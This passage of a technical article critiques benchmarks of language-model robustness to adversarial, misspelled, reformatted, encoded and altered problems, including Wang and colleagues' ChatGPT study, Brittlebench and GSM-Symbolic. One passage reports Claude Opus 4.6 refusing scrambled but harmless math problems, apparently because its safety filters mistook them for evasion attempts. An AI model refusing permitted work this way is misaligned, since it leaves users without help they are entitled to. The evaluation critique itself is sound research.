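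| GPT-NeoX | 56.4 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 54.0 | 59.5 | 70.0 | 39.4 | 12.3 |
| OPT | 53.9 | 58.0 | 47.6 | 52.7 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 44.5 | 0.3 |
| BLOOM | 59.0 | 56.8 | 48.7 | 50.0 | 73.6 | 66.5 | 28.0 | 0.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | 28.2 | 35.8 | 46.0 | 45.3 | 54.6 | 68.8 | 57.5 | 18.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.1 | 34.6 | 44.6 | 38.5 | 44.6 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 19.6 |
| ChatGPT | 18.0 | 24.7 | 39.9 | 34.5 | 32.2 | 55.3 | 60.6 | 20.2 |

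ChatGPT has the lowest failure score in all six adversarial columns, but Wang and colleagues claim only five wins. The results Microsoft published with the study's code probably explain this, because they include an eleventh model, T0, which beat ChatGPT on SST-2 with a score of 36.5 against 39.9. Wang and colleagues also appear to have copied two of T0's scores to Flan-T5-L by mistake. In the paper, Flan-T5-L has 58.3 on Flipkart and 8.4 on DDXPlus, but in Microsoft's list those scores belong to T0, and Flan-T5-L has 58.8 and 6.3.

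ChatGPT stood out much less on the unfamiliar data. On Flipkart it tied with DeBERTa-L, which has well under a hundredth of the parameters usually attributed to ChatGPT, and on DDXPlus it beat text-davinci-003 by 0.6.

ChatGPT did not score highest on translation either. Wang and colleagues scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's word sequences match those in a human-written reference. Text-davinci-003 scored 30.6, ChatGPT 26.3 and text-davinci-002 25.0, while two dedicated translation models scored 18.1 and 15.2. They found the translations by all three OpenAI models readable despite the altered English. But they did not have the models translate the unaltered English, so the scores measure how well each model translated these 30 sentences, not how much the alterations reduced translation quality.

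### Attack success rate or plain error rate

The same gap affects the main results. Wang and colleagues call the adversarial scores attack success rates. In simpler notation, their formula is:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{w_i}{r_i}$$

Here N is the number of items, w<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the model gets the altered version of item i wrong and 0 otherwise, and r<sub>i</sub> is 1 if it gets the original right and 0 otherwise. The formula divides by zero whenever the model gets an original question wrong, and if the model gets every original right, it gives the number of failures rather than a rate. The team presumably meant the standard attack success rate, but that requires the model's answers to the original questions, which the paper doesn't report.

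The numbers look like plain error rates on the altered items. All ten RTE scores match a whole number of errors out of 81. For example, ChatGPT's 24.7% is 20 errors and text-davinci-003's 34.6% is 28. The denominator of a true attack success rate would be the number of originals that the model got right, which would differ from model to model. Only about one in twelve percentages with one decimal place matches a whole number out of 81, so ten matches are very unlikely to be luck, even allowing for the scores that several models share.

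People wrote ANLI's items from scratch to fool a model, so there are no unaltered originals and its 55.3% can only be an error rate. Microsoft's example commands for the classification tasks also include only AdvGLUE, with no run on the original GLUE. A line-by-line check of the scoring code would be better evidence than these scores and commands. Even that might not settle every number, because Microsoft warns that the code alone does not reproduce the final results and that someone has to clean up the outputs by hand.

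The error rate on altered items depends on both a model's ability and its robustness. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) points out that accuracy under attack can rise while a model becomes less robust, if its ordinary accuracy rises faster than the attack success rate. Suppose a weak model gets 60% of the original items right and loses a tenth of those answers when the items change, while a stronger model gets 90% right and loses a sixth. If no wrong answers turn right, the weak model gets 46% of the altered items wrong and the stronger one only 25%, even though the stronger model loses a larger share of its right answers. ChatGPT's lead over text-davinci-003 could arise in the same way.

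The remedy is to test the model on the original examples too. Intel's *Adversarial GLUE Evaluation Suite* does this by scoring a model on both AdvGLUE and GLUE. However, Wang and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT's training data might include all of GLUE, which would make its accuracy drop look larger than it is.

### How much 81 items can show

ChatGPT's lead of 9.9 points on RTE is a difference of 8 items. The 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 17% to 35%, and the interval for text-davinci-003 from about 25% to 45%. Because both models answered the same items, the paired test from the previous section applies, but it requires the number of items each model got right and the other got wrong, which the published scores don't include. In the best case for ChatGPT, it got right everything that text-davinci-003 did and 8 items more, and p is 0.008. If text-davinci-003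 got just three items right that ChatGPT got wrong, the split is 11 to 3 and p rises to 0.057. The RTE result alone is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT was better.

The five AdvGLUE tasks together give a firmer answer. Converting the percentages back into errors gives the following counts.

| Task | Items | ChatGPT errors | text-davinci-003 errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 148 | 59 | 66 | 7 |
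| QQP | 78 | 14 | 43 | 29 |
| MNLI | 121 | 39 | 54 | 15 |
| QNLI | 148 | 51 | 57 | 6 |
| RTE | 81 | 20 | 28 | 8 |
| All five | 576 | 183 | 248 | 65 |

ChatGPT got 32% of these items wrong and text-davinci-003 got 43% wrong. Even without pairing the two models' answers by item, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 6 to 17 points. Nearly half of the gap comes from QQP, where text-davinci-003 did unusually badly, making 43 errors while its predecessor text-davinci-002 made 22. Without QQP, the gap shrinks to 7.2 points, with an interval of about 1 to 13. ChatGPT's lead is probably real, though that interval would be wider if several items are alterations of the same sentence.

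ANLI has enough items to support a comparison by itself. ChatGPT's lead over text-davinci-003 is 7.6 points, well beyond sampling error. Its lead over BART-L, a model with 407 million parameters and special training in inference, is only 2.4 points, and a confidence interval calculated without pairing the two models' answers runs from about −2 to 6. The study therefore does not show that ChatGPT was better than BART-L on these items.

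None of these intervals includes variation between runs, since Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs and no noise floor. They also used only one prompt for each task, which could easily have affected the results, and they acknowledge that better prompts could improve them. The paper's QQP prompt asks for "equivalent" or "not_equivalent", while a version in Wang's slides asks for "yes" or "no". A tester could run both versions to check whether the answer wording caused text-davinci-003's strange QQP score.

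### Two models with the same scores

GPT-J and BLOOM have identical scores in seven of the eight columns. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and BLOOM has 176 billion, and different groups trained them on different text, so their scores should not match to the first decimal place on so many tests.

The matching rows for BLOOM and GPT-J are more likely to come from each model giving the same answer to nearly every item than from a copying mistake. Models that always answer "entailment" get the same score because they all miss exactly the items with another label. On RTE, Flan-T5-L and BART-L also have 56.8, which is 46 errors out of 81, and Flan-T5-L has the same QQP and QNLI scores as BLOOM and GPT-J. A copying mistake between the BLOOM and GPT-J rows would not explain these other matches.

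The remaining scores are also consistent with a constant answer. On ANLI, a model that always gave the same label would get 66.5% wrong if 402 of the 1,200 items had that label, which is close to an even three-way split. On Flipkart, a model that called every review positive would get an F1 of 28.0 if about 72% of the reviews were positive and the team averaged F1 over three classes. That share is plausible for product reviews, though the team does not say how it averaged F1. In the results Microsoft published, BLOOM scores 49.7 on QNLI and GPT-J scores 50.0, and this slight difference is weak evidence against a copied row. Anyone can test the explanation by counting the labels in AdvGLUE's public development set, the part the team used.

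If the explanation is right, we can't learn anything about robustness from these two rows. A model that always gives the same answer has a true attack success rate of zero. Its error rate of around 50% on a two-way task shows that it did not do the task, perhaps because it had never learned to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues were surprised that most of the models did little better than random guessing, and inferred that most foundation models have poor zero-shot robustness. For at least some of these models, the better conclusion is that the prompt did not produce a usable answer.

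### Whether the reviews and diagnoses were unfamiliar

Wang and colleagues raise the most important objection to their own out-of-distribution results. ChatGPT is unlikely to have seen the specific items in the test datasets, which date from 2022, but product reviews and medical diagnoses are common on the web. A Flipkart review from 2022 is not a new kind of text for a model trained on years of product reviews. Wang and colleagues therefore call for data from rare domains. Later tests of GPT-4 on unfamiliar data face the same difficulty.

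The study also has no score on familiar data, meaning reviews that resemble the training data, so it cannot measure an accuracy drop or effective robustness. The authors say their results agree with the finding of Miller and colleagues that accuracy on unfamiliar data rises with accuracy on familiar data, but elsewhere they say the two can move in opposite directions. Their results cannot support either statement. The authors do suggest running the same tests on data from before 2021, which would have supplied part of the missing comparison.

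Poor labels make the Flipkart results even harder to interpret. One review begins "worst product dont buy" and reports that the product smoked and burned after a single use. It is labeled "positive", so ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 were both marked wrong for answering "negative". The paper prints only five reviews, chosen as illustrations, so the share of bad labels could be small. But six of the ten models score between 57.3 and 60.6, perhaps partly because bad labels limit how high any model can score. With 331 reviews, sampling error alone is about 5 points either way if F1 varies roughly as accuracy does, so the tie between ChatGPT and DeBERTa-L does not show that they classify reviews equally well.

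DDXPlus has only 100 patients, so a single diagnosis changes accuracy by one percentage point, which is more than ChatGPT's lead of 0.6 over text-davinci-003. Yet the authors conclude that ChatGPT is better than other language models at understanding dialogue. The larger lead of all three OpenAI models over the rest is more interesting. The authors suggest that size could explain it, but BLOOM is just as large and scored 0.1.

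A low score on DDXPlus does not necessarily mean that ChatGPT's diagnoses were wrong either. The authors report that it tended to offer suggestions and recommend further examination rather than name one disease. They asked for a one-word answer, although most of the listed conditions have longer names, and they processed some outputs by hand. They do not report how many answers were noncommittal or how they graded those answers. A noncommittal answer is poor evidence that the patient's record was unfamiliar to the model.

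Wang concludes in the slides that large language models have not solved out-of-distribution generalisation. That may well be true, but results on these two datasets cannot show it, because hard questions, bad labels and cautious answers would also lower scores on familiar material.

### Size, training and shortcuts

The best-supported finding is only that, in February 2023, ChatGPT made fewer errors than text-davinci-003 on a fixed set of altered sentences, but still got about a third of them wrong. Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of those errors, but probably not most. It is not yet known whether the alterations lowered ChatGPT's accuracy less than text-davinci-003's. Finding out would require testing both models repeatedly on the original and altered versions of the same sentences.

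The study is weak evidence about what makes a model robust. Wang and colleagues credit instruction tuning because Flan-T5-L roughly matched much larger models. It did well on SST-2 and MNLI, but its scores on QQP, QNLI and RTE are the same as those of GPT-J and BLOOM, which had no instruction tuning. The models also differ in design, size and training data, so a difference in scores between two models cannot be attributed to any one of these factors.

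The authors propose adding altered inputs to the training data, but they doubt that training could ever cover every possible attack. McCoy and colleagues' work with HANS gives some support to this doubt, because training BERT on extra examples helped mostly with sentences like those examples.

The team also did not set out to test for shortcuts. It counted errors without predicting which wrong answer a particular shortcut would produce. Two of the printed examples show how such a prediction could fail. A shortcut that made ChatGPT favour "not entailment" whenever a stray string came before the question would explain the Genghis Khan error, but not the error on an item about the qualifications for teaching in Canada. In that item, the string is "@KMcYo0", the right label is "not entailment", and ChatGPT answered "entailment". A rule that always pushes the answer one way would not produce both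 errors, though two items are far too few to settle anything.

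## Changing the wording and spelling without changing the meaning

To measure how much an alteration lowers accuracy, a tester takes questions with known answers, changes their wording or spelling, and checks that a person would still give the same answers. The tester then runs both versions through the model under the same settings. The first ChatGPT study could not measure this drop in accuracy.

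Several groups have since done this with much newer models. They report average losses ranging from about 3 points to more than 50, and much of that variation comes from how they built and graded the tests.

### Choosing the changes and checking the meaning

Each kind of change can go wrong in its own way.

| Change | Example | What the tester has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | "expkains" for "explains" | No number, symbol or option label has turned into a different valid one |
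| Spacing | "expl ains", or long gaps between words | The program that makes the changes skips code and equations |
| Padding | Five quotation marks before and after the prompt | The grading program can still find the answer |
| Paraphrase | A language model rewords the question | The new wording is no easier or narrower than the old |
| Option order | The right answer moves from A to C | The answer key moves with it, and no option refers to another, as "both A and B" does |
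| Format | Capitals, or a dash in place of a colon | People might plausibly use the format |

The tester then has to decide how many changes to make. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) altered one character in 5, 10, 20 or 30% of the words. Across four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, average accuracy fell from 74% on the originals to below 40% at the highest rate. Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, altered text much more heavily, selecting each word with a 50% chance and then altering each character in it with a 50% chance. An accuracy drop "under typos" therefore means little without the rate. The kind of error matters too. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) uses only slips that people make on an ordinary keyboard, which represent careless users better than random letters do. Testing several rates, including one measured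 from real messages, is safest.

Checking that an alteration preserves meaning is harder than it seems. Romanou and colleagues asked GPT-5 to compare 2,400 altered questions with the originals and judge whether each alteration had removed anything needed for the answer. It found five failures, such as a change that broke up the phrase "greater than", so they report that 99.8% of the alterations preserved the needed information. Three human experts also judged a smaller sample and agreed with one another 89% of the time. On a yes-or-no judgment, this means at least one expert saw lost information in a tenth of the pairs or more. The sample may have included deliberately bad examples, as Romanou and colleagues' check of paraphrases did, but they mention none here.

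Judging pairs side by side is also too easy a check, because seeing the original helps the judge read the altered version. A more convincing check would be to have people answer the altered questions without seeing the originals.

The original problems have to go through the same preparation as the changed versions. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) found that reversing the characters of a mathematical formula can accidentally create a control code that deletes a neighbouring character. They edited the formulas to prevent this, and made the same edits to the original problems.

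### How a typo reaches the model

A chat model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed list, and replaces each with a number. The list has about 33,000 entries for Mistral 7B and 256,000 for Gemma 2 9B. Developers commonly build it by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the pairs that occur together most often.

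A common word such as "explains" may be a single token. "Expkains" is not a token, so the tokenizer splits it into shorter ones, perhaps "exp", "k" and "ains". The two words look nearly the same to a person, but the model receives different numbers, and more of them. It has to work out the intended word from these tokens and the context.

In one example from Zhu and colleagues, typing errors lengthened a school mathematics problem from 48 tokens to 63, and Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer from the correct 14 to 4. The extra length probably didn't cause the mistake, since inserting fillers such as "um" and "you know" also lengthens a prompt but hardly affected accuracy. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5 9B scored 84.5% on the originals and 84.0% with fillers. It scored 70.6% when one word in ten had a letter replaced by one from a neighbouring key, and 56.9% when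 one word in ten had two letters swapped.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to broken tokens. Among 4,160 answers that were right on the original question, the odds of going wrong roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in token breakage. Their controlled experiment on 500 problems supports this explanation less clearly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.2% with keyboard errors and 66.2% with harmless padding of the same length, a difference of only ten problems. It scored 68.2% with swapped letters, although the swaps broke up as many tokens as the keyboard errors did. Errors typical of text scanners broke up even more tokens but barely affected the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

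Part of the loss on GSM8K has a simpler explanation, which is that the errors also hit numerals. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which changes the problem and its answer, so a model that solves the new problem correctly is marked wrong. When letter swaps hit a numeral, 77% of previously right answers became wrong, against 33% otherwise. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as the loss of evidence that the model cannot recover from the rest of the prompt. That is true, but a human reader could not recover it either, so these changes do not preserve the meaning.

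Altered numerals can't explain the whole drop, because keyboard errors lowered the four small models' scores by 14 to 17 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense. The effect also depends on which words contain the errors. In another experiment, on problems containing an irrelevant sentence, swapping letters in the part needed for the answer lowered scores by 21 points, compared with 2.5 points for an equally long irrelevant part.

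Correcting the text first worked poorly. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to keyboard errors on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but made results worse on text with swapped letters. When Llama 3.1 8B tried to correct the prompts itself, its BoolQ accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because it rewrote parts of the passages that the questions depended on.

### Formatting, and answers the grader cannot read

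PromptRobust, a 2023 benchmark of adversarial prompts, drew attention to changes that alter only the instructions. Another 2023 project, by Sclar and co-authors, looked at changes that leave every word intact. According to *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), it showed that formatting alone can cause large differences in accuracy, and argued that testers should report the variation across plausible formats. The formatting changes were as small as a different separator or a change of case. *POSIX* (2024) describes a measure of this variation called performance spread, which is the difference between the highest and lowest average score across a wide range of prompt templates.

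The spread mixes two problems. A different format may stop the model from finding the right answer, or it may only change how the model writes the answer, so that a grading program fails to recognise it. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT and Gemini models, on six benchmarks with 12 templates, and found that much of the reported sensitivity came from the grading. Some grading methods required exact wording and rejected synonyms. Others compared the probabilities the model gave to each option instead of having it write an answer.

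Grading can have effects of this size. On a test of cybersecurity knowledge in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Gemma 4 scored 86.6% when the tester compared option probabilities and 45.7% when the model wrote its answers. Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% with the first method and 85.9% with the second. These gaps are larger than almost any drop researchers have attributed to typing errors in large models.

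But grading is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) looks at the scores that models give to possible next tokens, which don't depend on a grader, and finds that the template affects them more than the question does. Testers can read a sample of the failed answers to find out which problem caused a drop.

### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues released Brittlebench in March 2026 and revised it in October. It applies 15 changes to six collections of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, logic, mathematics and common falsehoods. Six changes affect spelling, spacing or small words, three add padding, three add text such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and three are paraphrases written by GPT-4o. The team tested Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open models.

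All figures below are for prompts without worked examples. The four middle columns give the drop, in points, from the most damaging change in each group, and the published average is the mean of those four drops. The last column is the mean of all 15 drops, calculated from the detailed results.

| Model | Original accuracy | Spelling and spacing | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase | Published average | Mean of all 15 |
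|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
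| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 |

The published average differs from the plain mean because it uses the worst of several versions, which overstates the typical loss. Llama 3.1 8B loses more than twice as much as GPT-5 by the published average, but a similar amount by the plain mean.

Claude Opus 4.5 did well. Its score fell by 4.3 points when around half of the words could contain typing errors, and rewording lowered it by almost nothing. Romanou and colleagues note that the paraphrases may have been easier than the originals, since a language model tends to standardise the language when it rewords a text.

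Their headline figure, a fall of up to about 21%, comes from padding on Llama 3.1 8B. Putting quotation marks around the prompt cut the model's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%, a fall of 21.6 points, or about half. Guessing would score roughly 20 to 25% on these questions. When the prompt also contained worked examples, accuracy with the quotation marks was 10.7%, well below guessing. The most likely reason is that the model often gave answers the grader couldn't read, because the grader accepted only an option letter inside a specified tag.

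GPT-5 was, oddly, less accurate on the original questions than Qwen3 4B, a far smaller model. Each of the 12 changes other than padding lowered its accuracy by at least 3.5 points. Even extra spaces around punctuation did so, though they lowered no other model's accuracy by more than 1.1 points. Since the loss depends so little on the change, it suggests that something else differed between the runs, such as how long the model reasoned or whether it used the tag. The team ran each condition only once, so the loss can't be compared with the normal variation between identical runs.

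The grading of written answers raises similar doubts. Llama 3.3 70B solved 54% of the unaltered GSM8K problems in Brittlebench, but 92% and 95% of two 100-problem samples in Zhu and colleagues' work. On HumanEval, a programming test, spelling and spacing changes lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the broken words into its code, writing "numbe r" where the program needed "number", so the code would not run even where its logic was right.

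#### Splitting the variance

Brittlebench also measures how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the questions and how much from their presentation. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question, and P the version of it. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

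For each question, p is the share of versions that the model got right. The first part is the variance of p across the questions, and the second part is the average of p(1 − p). A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, adds nothing to the second part. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the sum of the two parts.

Suppose a model answers ten questions in five versions each. It always gets six right, always gets two wrong, and gets the other two right in three of the five versions. Its accuracy is 72%. The total variance is 0.202 and the part due to the prompt is 0.048, so the brittleness score is 0.048/0.202, or 24%. Suppose a better model differs only in always getting right the two questions that the first model always got wrong. Its score is higher, at 65%, although the same two questions are unstable.

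Brittleness scores are therefore a poor way to compare models or benchmarks of different difficulty. Romanou and colleagues found that presentation accounts for roughly half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. It accounts for over half on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, which they suggest is because many models already perform about equally well on it.

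The result does show that a small average drop can hide many differences in individual results. For a model with 80% accuracy, the total variance is 0.16. If half of that comes from prompt sensitivity, the model gets different results on two versions of the same question about one time in six, even if its average accuracy drops by only 2 points. Some of those differences would also occur if the same prompt were run twice. The researchers acknowledge this and call their figure an upper limit on the effect of changing the prompt.

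The same caution applies to rankings. A single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, but some of these models scored within a few points of each other, so rerunning the original questions might also have reordered them.

#### Size and robustness to noise

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost about as much on average as the 4-billion-parameter one. Other studies of open models disagree about the effect of size. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, examined 50 models and found that larger models and fine-tuned models were less sensitive. They measured how changing a prompt alters the way its parts jointly affect the model's output score. That score can change without affecting whether the answer is right.

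*LANTERN* (2026) found no clear link between a model's size and how much accuracy it lost to typing errors. Phi-4 had the largest drop on MuSR, a reasoning test, at 9.79%, while Llama 3.2 1B, which may have had little accuracy to lose, improved slightly. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving weak models out of its main comparison. Among 28 models that did reasonably well at identifying what a user wants, typing errors did the most damage, and writing everything in lower case had no measurable effect. Qwen2 7B had the highest original accuracy but lost nearly nine times as many points to typing errors as Qwen2.5 7B. The test used only 500 messages and one random set of errors, but such a large gap between two models of the same size suggests that differences in training matter at least as much as the number of parameters.

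### Problems written in code

The Robust Reasoning Benchmark is a much harsher test. Golikov and colleagues took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, and rewrote them in 13 ways that a short program can reverse. One version spells every word backwards. Another alternates the letters of two problems, and the model has to answer only one of them. In others, the text runs up and down the columns of a grid or zigzags across several rows. The prompt includes the rule whenever the model needs one, along with an instruction to decode the problem before solving it.

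GPT-5.4 with reasoning set very high lost 3% on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. The five open models did much worse, with average losses of up to 54%. Several of them scored zero on versions that split words into single letters, which removes the familiar tokens. Even Gemini scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran along the columns in the same way.

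Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training or filters misclassify scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules, though they did not test this. The refusals are a failure for a user with an odd-looking document, but they are almost no evidence of whether Claude can solve the problems.

These changes preserve meaning but are very different from natural noise, since people don't type questions in a zigzag by accident. The model also has to decode the text before it can solve the problem, and it can fail at that step. The researchers consider the codes trivial for a person with pen and paper, but report no test with people. A tester could separate the two tasks by asking the model only to decode the text, then counting its solutions only on problems it decoded correctly.

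Long answers can also lower a model's score, because the benchmark stops each answer at about 32,000 tokens and counts cut-off answers as wrong. On one version, Nemotron 7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and got nothing right, so it probably reached the limit on many problems. In a separate experiment, the team gave models several ordinary problems in a row and graded only the last. Every open model, including those with up to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate. Some of the loss on the coded problems may therefore come from writing pages of decoding first, rather than from the code itself.

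The benchmark is good evidence that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can solve competition problems without seeing them in their familiar form. If the models had relied only on recognising the surface text, most of these codes should have sharply reduced their performance. The result does not rule out memorised answers, because the models could have recognised a problem after decoding it.

### Whether reasoning protects a model

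Zhu and colleagues claim that misspellings harm a model's accuracy more when it reasons before answering. They tested GPT-5.4 on 100 questions from each of four collections, with keyboard errors in a tenth of the words. Average accuracy dropped by 9.3 points with reasoning switched off and 14.7 points with it set to high. They argue that the drop is larger with reasoning because a long chain of thought carries early misreadings through more steps.

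| Collection | Keyboard errors, reasoning off | Keyboard errors, reasoning high | Swapped letters, reasoning off | Swapped letters, reasoning high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (questions on a passage) | 11 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 6 | 23 | −3 | 8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4 | 9 | 15 | 23 |

The figures are accuracy drops in percentage points. Each collection has 100 questions, so one point is one question. Under keyboard errors, the gap between the two settings is 22 questions out of 400, and HellaSwag accounts for 17 of them. The gap averages 1.7 points across the other three collections, and reasoning helped on PIQA.

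The published scores do not include the number of flips, which affects the uncertainty in the 5.5-point gap. If keyboard errors never turned a wrong answer into a right one, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 1 to 10 points. If they did so on just 4% of questions in each setting, it would run from about −0.4 to 11.4 points and include zero. Both calculations treat the settings as independent, and question-by-question results could narrow the interval. Scores based on 100 questions can also be unreliable. For example, when GPT-4o answered GSM8K problems directly, keyboard errors seemed to improve its accuracy from 42% to 50%.

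The table also suggests that some edits changed numbers or option labels as well as spelling. Keyboard errors did more damage than swapped letters on every collection except GSM8K, where swaps did more. Swapping digits changes the numbers in a mathematics problem. A keyboard error can change a one-letter option label, such as A or B, but a swap cannot because it needs two letters. Anyone repeating the test should leave numerals and labels unchanged.

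Brittlebench gives weak evidence for the opposite. Romanou and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 the same questions with and without a chain of thought, and altered the questions by adding typing errors, removing small words and inserting extra spaces. These changes lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without a chain of thought (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with one (from 93.02% to 90.64%). The comparison covers tens of thousands of questions and excludes any for which the grading program could not read an answer.

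The 0.41-point improvement is statistically significant, but it is small and depends on the choice of score. Noise raised the error rate from 8.00% to 10.79% without a chain of thought, a factor of 1.35, and from 6.98% to 9.36% with one, a factor of 1.34. The chain of thought made the model more accurate on questions with and without noise, but noise increased errors by almost the same proportion whether or not the model used one.

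So there is no good evidence here that reasoning makes a model much more fragile to spelling errors, and little evidence that it protects against them. The two studies also used different models and different ways of getting them to reason. Studies that directly vary the length of reasoning are more relevant to this question. A fair repeat of the GPT-5.4 test would need at least 1,000 questions and several runs of each version at each reasoning setting. It should also include current models, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer ones than any tested here.

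## Changing the numbers, premises or irrelevant details of a problem

A misspelling doesn't change the task, but changing a number or adding a fact may. Before the test, the tester has to decide whether each edit should keep the right answer the same, change it, or leave the problem without one. Suppose a problem asks how many pencils a shop has if it has 12 boxes of 8, so that the right answer is 96.

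| Edit | Right answer | A revealing wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Add "5 boxes are blue" | 96 | 56, from leaving out the blue boxes |
| Change 12 boxes to 13 | 104 | 96, the old answer |
| Add "one pencil is missing from each box" | 84 | 96, from ignoring the new fact |
| Delete the number of pencils in a box | None | 96, or any other number |

A model that turns every number into a calculation fails the test with the blue boxes, but a model that always answers 96 passes it, so a test needs more than one kind of edit to detect both.

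A wrong answer to a changed problem can have at least four causes. The model may remember the original problem, the new numbers may make the arithmetic harder, the model may reasonably assume that an irrelevant detail matters, or it may follow an unsound shortcut, such as subtracting whenever a sentence mentions a smaller group. Giving the model a calculator should remove arithmetic errors, and telling it that some details are irrelevant should remove errors caused by reasonable assumptions. Memory and shortcuts would each lead to particular wrong answers, so the tester should record the answers as well as the score.

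### Making new versions that are no harder

A template replaces the details of a problem with variables. For the pencil problem, a program could choose 5 to 20 boxes and 6 to 12 pencils per box, then multiply the two numbers to get the answer. These ranges give 112 versions. The template also needs conditions that keep the story sensible. For instance, there can't be more blue boxes than boxes in total.

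The best-known test of this kind is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which used templates to generate 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems. Programs checked that the original values met each template's conditions and produced the original answer. The researchers read ten versions from each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two of the tested models had solved.

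These checks catch wrong answer keys, but they don't show that the new versions are equally hard. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, looked at the template that the Apple team printed as an illustration. The original problem has 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls. The template can't generate that problem because it allows only 100 to 500 toys and 85 to 200 bouncy balls. This is hard to reconcile with the check on original values, unless the check didn't apply the ranges.

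A tester can measure the load that numbers put on a model. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, add up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in a question:

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

γ is about 2 for 12 boxes of 8 pencils and about 4 for 120 boxes of 80 pencils, although both problems are solved the same way. The measure is rough because it ignores fractions and carrying, but it is enough to detect when the numbers in a template have grown.

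Writing templates by hand is slow, so *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write them. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The model writes the formula 48 + 48/2, and a program accepts it only if it gives the known answer, 72. The model then proposes new values, here 30 friends and "a fifth as many", and the program computes 30 + 30/5 = 36. Editing the text is the difficult step, because a problem may mention the same quantity twice. If the edit misses one mention, the question no longer matches its answer key.

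If people who have seen neither version also do worse on the new one, some of a model's drop is due to difficulty.

### Irrelevant facts and Alice's sisters

In 2023 Shi and co-authors took 100 school mathematics problems and made many variants of each by adding one irrelevant sentence. For example, one problem gives facts about Jessica and Claire and asks for Jessica's age, and the added sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years earlier. The researchers mainly tested code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. They counted how many of the problems it could originally solve it still solved with every type of added sentence, and found that it was at most 18%.

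The 18% figure is a worst-case score, and the main test set had 4,000 questions, or about 40 versions per problem. A model with an independent 95% chance on each version would get all 40 right only 13% of the time. Irrelevant sentences could therefore mislead the model, but a typical one lowered accuracy much less than 18% suggests. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information also helped, which suggests that some of the errors came from the model's guess about what it was supposed to do.

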